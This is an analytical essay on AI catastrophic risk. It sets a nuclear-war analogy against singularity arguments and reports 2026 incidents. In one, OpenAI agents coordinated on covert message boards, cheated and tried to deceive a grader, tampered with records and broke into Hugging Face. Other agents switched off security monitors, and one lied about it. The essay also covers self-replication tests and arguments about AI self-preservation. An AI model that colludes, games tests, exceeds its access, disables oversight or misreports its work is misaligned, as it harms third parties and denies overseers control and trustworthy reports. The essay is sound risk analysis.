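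MIRI makes a similar point about chess. If you were trapped on a giant chessboard and Deep Blue controlled a knight that could crush you, you would care much more about how well it selected moves than about whether it was literally *playing*. But Deep Blue had only 64 squares to consider, and planning in the outside world is far harder. MIRI concedes that nobody can rule out that AI would need something like human consciousness to match our planning. Conscious supremacy is therefore a better objection to premise 1 than Searle's, because it is about what unconscious systems can do rather than how to describe what they do.

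### Dangerous tools without minds

*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, supports premise 1 while rejecting much of what people usually say about AI risk. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similar. The two writers are technology optimists who have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental apocalypse, and they claim no special knowledge of AI. They don't believe AI is close to consciousness or to acting on motives of its own. They still think it is dangerous, because software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

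Their main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents broke into it during a security evaluation. They communicated covertly on message boards, violated their instructions and covered up cheating. To many people this looked like intent. The writers explain it through training. When a model cheated and nobody noticed, it received a reward, which reinforced both the cheating and the cover-up. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets, disabled the safeguards used in its commercial products, and ran the agents in a poorly secured environment. If this explanation is right, training reinforced the habits that earned rewards, and the agents carried those habits into a setting where they did real harm.

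Separately, the writers are skeptical of extinction estimates, which they think look precise and scientific but often depend on assumptions and chains of events that people haven't examined carefully. Their example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads but found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing very potent greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads. They write that an AI-enabled nuclear war would be "unthinkable" even if it left survivors, so they consider extinction the wrong standard for judging AI safety. They also worry that attention to remote scenarios distracts from more obvious ways governments, criminals and others could misuse AI.

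This is a reasonable complaint about the estimates, but it doesn't show that the risk of extinction is low, because an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high. The writers also observe that every high-profile incident involved models being trained or tested, and they find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. That counts against claims that disaster is imminent, but it has nothing to do with consciousness. They accept that unconscious software can cause a catastrophe but doubt that it would be existential.

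### When people believe an AI is conscious

People's beliefs about whether an AI is conscious could also matter. They might hesitate to switch off an AI that begged them not to, whereas nobody hesitates to dismantle a warhead for the warhead's sake. In Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?*, a researcher recalls that dozens of ChatGPT users got in touch early in 2025 to ask whether the model was conscious, because it had been claiming that it was "waking up". Their questions don't show that they would refuse to switch it off.

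The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worries about giving AI legal rights. He told The Guardian that advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", as Landymore reports in *Drive to Survive*. An engineer who caught a protected agent misbehaving might then have to persuade a court before shutting it down, and a fast-moving agent could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

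Fernandez and colleagues compare four futures according to whether AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. In each, they look for ways that disempowerment could happen, their term for humans losing their autonomy and dominant position.

| AI is conscious | Society believes it | Routes to disempowerment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Misalignment, failed cooperation, exploited trust, retaliation | High |
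| No | Yes | Misalignment, failed cooperation, exploited trust | High |
| Yes | No | Misalignment, retaliation | Medium |
| No | No | Misalignment | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments. "Exploited trust" means that AI systems deceive people or do dangerous things under cover of their legal protections. Cooperation could fail if society tried to meet the needs of a vast number of AI systems and left too little for humans. In this comparison, the risk depends more on what people believe about AI consciousness than on whether they are right. Even so, Fernandez and colleagues think the worst case overall is that AI is conscious and society fails to notice, because enormous numbers of AI systems could suffer.

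Refusing to protect AI systems also has dangers. VanRullen describes an "I, Robot" scenario, in which an advanced AI turns on humanity because it is conscious and people have mistreated it. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a reply to Bengio's article with Eric Elmoznino, argues that a misaligned AI might be less likely to cooperate with humans if it had no right to self-preservation. This could happen even without resentment, because an agent that predicts people will shut it down whatever it does has less to gain by cooperating.

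In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) wants to avoid the dilemma by building AI that no credible theory of consciousness could count as conscious. He proposes making neural networks more like a lookup table, a gigantic list that pairs every input with an output. Even if such a table gave intelligent answers, it would have almost no inner workings for a theory of consciousness to apply to. Hoel is especially concerned that an AI might conclude that its own welfare matters more than ours and kill everyone for moral reasons. An AI with good grounds for believing it had no experiences couldn't reason that way.

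People would probably find it easier to switch off an AI that has no experiences, but it is less clear that the AI would accept being switched off. An agent that avoids shutdown to finish a task isn't protecting its own welfare, so it would have the same incentive after learning that it has no experiences. Hoel concedes that an unconscious AI might still resist shutdown for the greater good, and that deception and runaway self-improvement would remain problems. Graziano proposes the opposite, that we should make AI conscious so that it can care about us. Nobody can yet test which of them is right, because there is no agreed way to tell whether an AI is conscious.

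Proof that AI has no experiences might not settle the moral question either. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) defends switching off an AI that pleads for its existence, arguing that only living, self-organizing systems can be conscious. But *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems could have moral standing even if they never experience anything. If many people came to agree, calls to protect AI would continue whatever scientists discovered about consciousness. Such beliefs could make people less willing to use the controls they have, which is a reason to take premise 3 of the nuclear model more seriously, but they don't make the danger depend any more on AI being conscious.

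### Consciousness in the singularity model

The singularity model's leading authors say that it doesn't depend on AI becoming conscious. VanRullen calls the idea that AI will doom us once it becomes conscious a common media trope. Bostrom put the question of consciousness aside in his replies to objections like Searle's. The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, did the same in a 2010 paper on the singularity. In a passage that a commenter quotes in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behavior and argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent".

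Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares left machine consciousness out of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, they guess that a superintelligence wouldn't need subjective experience, much as a robot arm doesn't need blood. They think it would need to model itself extremely well, but that human-style consciousness is only one way to do that. They say their argument doesn't depend on this guess.

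Removing consciousness from the case for AI risk will not satisfy some skeptics. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao traces special fears of AI to a habit of attributing exaggerated human traits to machines. Those traits include intentionality and general intelligence as well as consciousness, so an argument that still relies on general intelligence answers only part of his objection.

Premise 1 therefore doesn't distinguish the nuclear model from the singularity model. The main worry behind each would remain even if someone proved that no machine could ever be conscious.

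## How people lose control of AI agents, and the incidents of 2026

Premise 2 of the nuclear model predicts that people will deploy agents with both capability and access, and premise 3 holds that human control over them can fail. Premise 2 has largely come true. By October 2026 OpenAI was using agents for its own programming work, and one of them had used its access to switch off alerts meant for the company's security team. Control had already failed more seriously in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company. But most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing or training agents, often with safeguards switched off, so they are better evidence that control can fail than that it is failing in everyday use.

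### From delegation to lost control

People usually lose control of an agent through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable. Suppose a retailer with a backlog of complaints gives an agent access to the inbox and the refund system and tells it to reduce the number of open complaints. The retailer wants satisfied customers but measures open complaints, and the agent finds that a full refund will close almost any of them. About one complaint in 500 reports a dangerous fault, such as a heater that caught fire. The agent closes these with a refund too, so no engineer hears about the faults.

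Suppose also that the agent closes 3,000 complaints a night, about six of them reports of this kind, and that the staff have time to check 100 the next day. The chance that none of the 100 is a safety report is (499/500)^100, about 82 percent, so on most days the reviewers find nothing wrong. When they finally find a safety report, they can easily switch off the agent, but by then the retailer has spent weeks selling more heaters. This counts as a loss of control in the plain sense, because the correction came too late to prevent the harm.

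The same gap between target and intention appears when developers train AI models. They call it *reward hacking* when a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the July break-in that the problem exists in all current frontier language models. In one example, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where OpenAI kept the original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so training made the behavior more likely. OpenAI patches most of the reward hacks it finds. But users sometimes want a clever shortcut, so it is hard to train a model to avoid only the bad ones.

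### Power-seeking

Switching off the retailer's agent would have worked, but a more worrying possibility is an agent that interferes with its own shutdown. This is one form of *power-seeking*, which means acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown because doing so helps with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this behavior. For example, an agent with an administrator's password has more ways to finish nearly any computing job than one without it.

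The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith developed this idea into a careful argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, science, business or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They are also *strategically aware*, meaning that they plan using a reasonably accurate model of what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith then estimates the probability of each step toward disaster by 2070, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

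| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
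| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent.

None of the steps requires an intelligence explosion. Human engineers could build such a system by ordinary research, and it would only have to beat people at some of the things that bring power. The argument is therefore at least as useful to someone who holds the nuclear model as to someone who holds the singularity model. The second step is also a more careful version of premise 2, because it gives a reason people would deploy these systems instead of just predicting that they will.

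The numbers are Carlsmith's own guesses. The people he asked to review the argument gave totals from far below 1 percent to more than 75 percent. Nate Soares, who was at the high end, objected that splitting a prediction into many steps tends to make the total look small. The third step is probably the hardest to check, because it is about systems whose faults don't show until after people have deployed them. The incidents of 2026 are mainly relevant to the fourth step. Some involved agents gathering access that nobody had given them, but the incidents caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage.

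### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see what the models could do. It relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

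Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents with an impossible task and a large computing budget kept looking for some other way to pass. On July 8 one of them left a request for help where other agents could find it, and within three hours about 50 agents were using the same place as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the agents' reasoning, which is the text a model writes before it acts. It counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

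Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the "flag", a piece of data that proves a task is complete. They could have submitted it, but they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this grader. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

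The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted clues about how the grader worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the tasks. In both accounts, they were trying to score well on a test. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. The next day agents began running their own programs on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator control of several groups of machines.

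About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. In their reasoning, they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wrote that it would help the group. Some agents had become coordinators and gave out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would be useful to the rest. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and the company thinks the agents kept doing so in a setting where nobody wanted it.

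The agents copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and some private data. They also had the ability to change the company's private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Safeguards on commercial AI models hindered the investigation because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

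Hugging Face caught the intruders; OpenAI neither discovered the attack nor stopped it. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then the attack was over. A large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR thinks some outside process ended them, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. In the examples METR gives, agents that lost their access told the others or waited for it to come back. The agents had collected a great deal of power when it seemed useful, but the ones in these examples didn't fight to keep it.

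On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to a separate problem on its own network. Agents running on another internal model had found material that the earlier agents left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials, and on July 20 they realized that the two companies were probably looking into the same attack. They stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by July 23 had shut down all work with that family of models.

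At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work. About 7 percent succeeded on a small scale, leaving a record that didn't match what had happened. In every case METR saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated grader, never people. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but a false record would also mislead a human investigator.

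METR's findings have some unusual weaknesses. Its team had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand transcripts, most of them very long, so it had to let GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do much of the reading. METR can't rule out that the model lied in its analysis. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove information that wasn't public. METR also admits it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

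### Why nobody stopped the agents in June

Agents had been misbehaving at OpenAI for two months before the attack. In May, during training, one agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. Later that month an internal team saw agents using this first message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who investigated correctly traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

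On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked out a software service they shared. OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. The next day the agents had a new message board, and they soon got out through a different weakness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

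*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking at the whole organization, not just the agents or the flaw that let them out. It borrows a method that engineers use in industries where accidents kill people, which treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives instructions to a process and receives information back through sensors. It decides what to do next based on its own picture of what the process is doing. If that picture is wrong, or the information arrives late, an accident can happen even though every part works as designed.

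Engineers using the method first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, ask which control actions could be unsafe, and work out how each could happen. The map can include managers, company rules and regulators as well as machines.

On June 27 OpenAI's sensor worked and the staff understood where the signal came from, but they misjudged the danger. OpenAI concedes that the significance of the agents' communication "was not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". During the false alarm of June 1980, NORAD's staff couldn't see what their own system was sending out. People at OpenAI did have the information, but the people in charge didn't stop the tests in response. A better-behaved model would have helped, and so would a rule to end the test when an agent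 is caught outside its limits.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge limits to the method. It doesn't deal with alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the right goals. They have worked it out in detail only for a simple arrangement with one controller, and they list systems with many AI agents among the cases they haven't fully covered. The Hugging Face attack was such a case. They also leave open whether the method would work for AI that surpasses human ability.

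### Other tests and training runs that reached real systems

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests, and it found three incidents across six of them (quoted in Willison, 2026). The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player has to find information hidden on another machine. The machines should all have been fictional, but *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a misconfigured test let the models reach three real organizations.

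The three models behaved differently when they saw evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and carried on after recognizing that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real computers downloaded in the hour it was available. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was genuine. These details come from IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*.

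The first of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic knew. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the organizations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on July 23. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A company that runs tests on this scale can expect even very rare behavior to turn up several times a year.

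The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into real organizations' systems.

In all these tests, people had asked the agents to hack something, but an internal OpenAI agent hacked the Australian Medicare portal without being asked. On June 19 the agent, which had been assigned to research medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a website where the government publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

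The agent retrieved non-public data, read parts of the site's internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted anything. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, lists the case among incidents that occurred during training or evaluation, along with another in which an agent altered a third party's database. So the Medicare agent wasn't deployed, but its research task was one that people commonly give to deployed agents.

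Nobody stopped the agent while it was inside the portal. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, nearly eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. Slow communication then added to the delay. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff found the message in a routine check the next day, but the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it for nine days.

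OpenAI disclosed in September that its models had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

### Agents doing real work

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes the two clearest examples from outside training and testing. Both happened in October and involved agents that OpenAI's own staff were using for programming. On October 3 an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later staff discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a monitor from a program while changing the program to match another that had none. The agent denied this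 when the user asked about it.

The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI has seen several other cases in which agents started software with monitoring switched off. It doesn't know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid being watched, and it is building tests to find out. The false denial is harder to explain as eagerness, though a single lie isn't much evidence of a settled tendency.

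Neither agent is known to have done anything harmful while the monitoring was off. The cases are important because the agents weakened the tools that people would use to notice a more serious problem. The Breakthrough Journal essay had observed that every high-profile incident involved models in training or testing. That is no longer quite true, although both agents were working inside the company that made them rather than for a customer.

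Five days before the October cases were reported, three US government bodies published voluntary advice on "control incidents". According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. A control incident need not be a loss of control, because people may still be able to stop the agent at any time. The agencies wrote the advice for training and evaluation, but the October cases would fit the definition fairly well if the agents' actions count as significant.

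An attack by an AI agent is misuse, not a loss of control, if the person running the agent wanted the attack. In October, for example, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported that an outsider had used AI agents to break into its systems and obtain customers' names and email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*. The same month, agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). In December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to get its cloud credentials, while related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two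 Other Companies* (2026). The Anthropic and Perplexity cases would support premise 3 only if whoever was running the agents hadn't meant them to attack.

It is hard to tell how typical these incidents are. The security company Manifold has collected 59 public reports, dating from July 2025 to September 2026, of agents doing harm that their operators didn't intend. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, so it has an interest in publicizing them. But its list could easily be incomplete, since Anthropic and OpenAI both found cases only when they searched for them.

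### Configuration errors or loss of control?

Most of these events can also be described as ordinary security failures. Companies connected test environments to real networks by mistake, people left credentials on the public internet, and staff didn't follow up on alarms. On this view, the agents did what their training and tasks encouraged, and the remedy is better security. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously.

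OpenAI has some evidence for this reading. After the attack, it measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the software and instructions that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones at Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. These are the companies' own claims, and OpenAI calls some of its experiments preliminary. It also ran them when it already knew what kind of behavior to look for. Still, a hundredfold difference is a good reason not to estimate the danger of deployed agents from tests in which the developer had removed the safeguards.

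Someone who holds the nuclear model can accept nearly all of this. Nuclear accidents begin with ordinary faults too. Simulated data got into a live display in 1979, and one bad chip caused the alarm of June 1980. Those faults were dangerous because of the weapons connected to them. Premise 3 is only that control can fail, and the cause could be a strange new kind of mind or a badly configured network.

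The misconfigured test explains how Anthropic's models were able to reach real systems, but not why one model stopped when it concluded that its target was real while another carried on. Some of that difference probably comes from the models themselves, although six runs are too few to rule out chance. Unlike a faulty chip, agents can also look for other faults, so a small configuration mistake matters more when hundreds of persistent agents are searching for it. When OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about in early July, agents found a new one within days.

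In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators gives the personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get. The first claim is easier to defend, because the attack was large, coordinated and unintended, and the company responsible learned of it from events outside its control. But companies have kept finding and disclosing smaller incidents since then, so there have already been more warnings, though milder ones.

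### Self-replication

People regained control in every case so far. On Uuk and colleagues' scale, these were deviations or at most bounded losses of control, because someone could still interrupt the agents. OpenAI ended its incident by shutting down the models and locking away their weights. Shutting down a model works only if the developer knows where every copy is. OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family of models by July 23, but on July 29 it found another version still running on its own computers. An AI system that had copied itself to machines elsewhere would be much harder to stop.

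AISI has tested for this ability since before the incidents of 2026. Its 2025 RepliBench tests broke self-replication into parts, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a developer's systems, and keeping the copy running. With ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, though on only 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Success in AISI's self-replication tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

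AISI cautioned that a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. Its tests took place in simplified environments, and a model that can do most of the steps separately may still fail to do them all in a row. A model that succeeds at each of ten independent steps 90 percent of the time will complete all ten in a single attempt only about 35 percent of the time. Outside the laboratory, providers would also try to detect the copies and shut them down.

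This caution was reasonable in 2025, but it is less reasonable for the models of late 2026. The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked for days, shared their discoveries and obtained other people's cloud credentials without help, and any of these abilities would make self-replication easier. However, they used their access to pursue a test score, and nobody has shown that they could have copied themselves.

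## From lost control to a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war

Premise 4 of the nuclear model is that a failure of control over AI agents could be as destructive as a nuclear war. The worst incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, affected only computer systems and data. To kill millions of people, an agent would need a means of killing on that scale and enough time to use it before people stopped it.

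"As destructive as a nuclear war" could mean anything from 27 million direct deaths, in the smallest war in the soot models, to 5.3 billion people without food, in the largest. An AI disaster could be as destructive as the smallest war without coming close to the largest, and neither level of destruction would necessarily cause human extinction.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation in May 2025, examines whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, suspected that people were too numerous, adaptable and scattered for AI to wipe out. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively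 an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse of civilization that left survivors.

The team looked first at nuclear war. Even an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely fail to kill everyone. There are too few warheads to hit every settlement or to make all farmland radioactive, and setting fire to the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

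To cause extinction, a disease would have to kill almost everyone. If it killed 99.99 percent of people, more than 800,000 would survive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving only 8,000 survivors would take a death rate of 99.9999 percent, even as frightened communities cut themselves off from one another. Vermeer calls this route plausible. The report seems more guarded. In the extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could neither establish that extinction was likely nor rule it out.

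The third threat was malicious geoengineering, a deliberate attempt to wreck the climate. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move toward the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that might falsify its hypothesis, although they were unsure what AI would add.

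In all three cases, the team concluded, an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that do the killing, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and didn't notice what it was doing
- the ability to keep running and acting after the people who maintain it had died

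Vermeer thinks developers could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. But premise 4 requires much less. An agent could set off a nuclear war by mistake without aiming to kill anyone, and the number of deaths wouldn't depend on whether the agent survived. RAND's nuclear scenario even supports premise 4, since Vermeer describes a nuclear war begun by AI as cataclysmic, though short of extinction.

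The first condition on the list is the most disputable. RAND's team found extinction implausible unless somebody, or some AI, was aiming for it. Eden's example of the sea mink suggests otherwise, because hunters exterminated the animal when they wanted only its fur. RAND's view is convincing for diseases and greenhouse gases. Nobody would accidentally produce hundreds of millions of tonnes of a dangerous gas and hide it from inspectors. But RAND's three scenarios leave out the one that worries people who hold the singularity model, in which a superintelligence takes over land and energy for some other purpose and people die as a side effect.

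In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory challenges a different assumption. It argues that an AI that had already taken control would be in no hurry. Survivors on a remote island would be a much smaller obstacle to a plan that can take centuries than to one that has to succeed in a year. The AI would not need advanced technology either, since past genocides show how many people a ruler can kill by ordering some of the population to murder the rest.

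This explains well how an all-powerful AI might kill everyone, but not how the AI becomes all-powerful, which is the difficult part of premise 4. If humanity permanently lost its power to an AI, that would already be an existential catastrophe on the broader definition, even before anyone died. RAND's narrow focus on extinction leaves this outcome out.

RAND's team also recognized that threats could combine. A disease wouldn't have to be as lethal if a nuclear war followed it, and a small remaining population might not survive the next natural disaster. A global catastrophe could therefore become existential later, through an event AI had no part in.

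### AI in nuclear command

AI could most directly cause destruction on the scale of a nuclear war by helping to start one. According to The Sociable, RAND's report describes how this might happen. A government could deliberately make AI part of its nuclear decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions with propaganda about an enemy's intentions or falsified technical data, such as radar tracks of missiles that don't exist. Or, if safeguards were weak, an AI could take control of nuclear systems without permission, probably through computer networks.

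*Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* describes six ways in which using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. Even an AI that isn't connected to a missile could contribute. If it analyzes satellite pictures and wrongly reports that a rival is fueling its rockets, leaders may believe the report and act on it.

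AI could reduce the time leaders have to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, though people often expect it to give them more time because it can analyze data faster than officers can. If a country feared that a rival could use AI to find and destroy its missiles quickly, it would have a stronger reason to launch them at the first warning. *AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026) cites an argument by James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals on which stability depends.

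AI might reduce the number of false warnings and still make war more likely. If a warning system raises 100 false alarms a year, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of fooling the officers who check it, the yearly chance of a disastrous mistake is about 1 percent. If new AI software cuts the false alarms to ten, but the officers come to trust it so much that each remaining alarm has a one in 500 chance of fooling them, the yearly chance rises to about 2 percent. These numbers are invented, but the tendency to accept what a usually reliable machine reports is real, and engineers call it *automation bias*.

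Using one system to combine all the evidence also carries a danger. In 1979, officers caught the false alarm because radar and satellite data contradicted NORAD's computers. If a single AI had merged those sources into one summary, a fault in the AI could have hidden the contradiction.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision. The 2024 statement added China but is narrower, because it doesn't mention the information that leads up to the decision. Neither promise is a treaty or comes with inspections. Both would allow a president to order a launch a minute after an AI reports an attack.

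Some analysts think the decision will stay political whatever the software does, because a leader weighs alliances, public opinion and the likely reply, and answers for the result. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that AI's most important effect will be on how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining, rather than on who launches. This is a fair objection to stories in which a computer seizes the missiles. It is less reassuring about premise 4, because a badly informed leader can still make a political decision that starts a war. If Petrov had told his superiors in 1983 that the missiles were real, they would have been making a political decision based on false information.

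A government might also choose to weaken human control to make its nuclear threats more credible, a strategy consistent with Schelling's thinking. Payne mentions experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which threats backed by an automated system could be more credible because they left people less able to back down. The 2022 and 2024 promises to keep humans in control therefore have to hold in a crisis, when a leader may see an advantage in breaking them.

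### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne mainly studies how language models behave when they play the leaders. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as heads of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they were going to do and then simultaneously chose what they would actually do. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the game randomly replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

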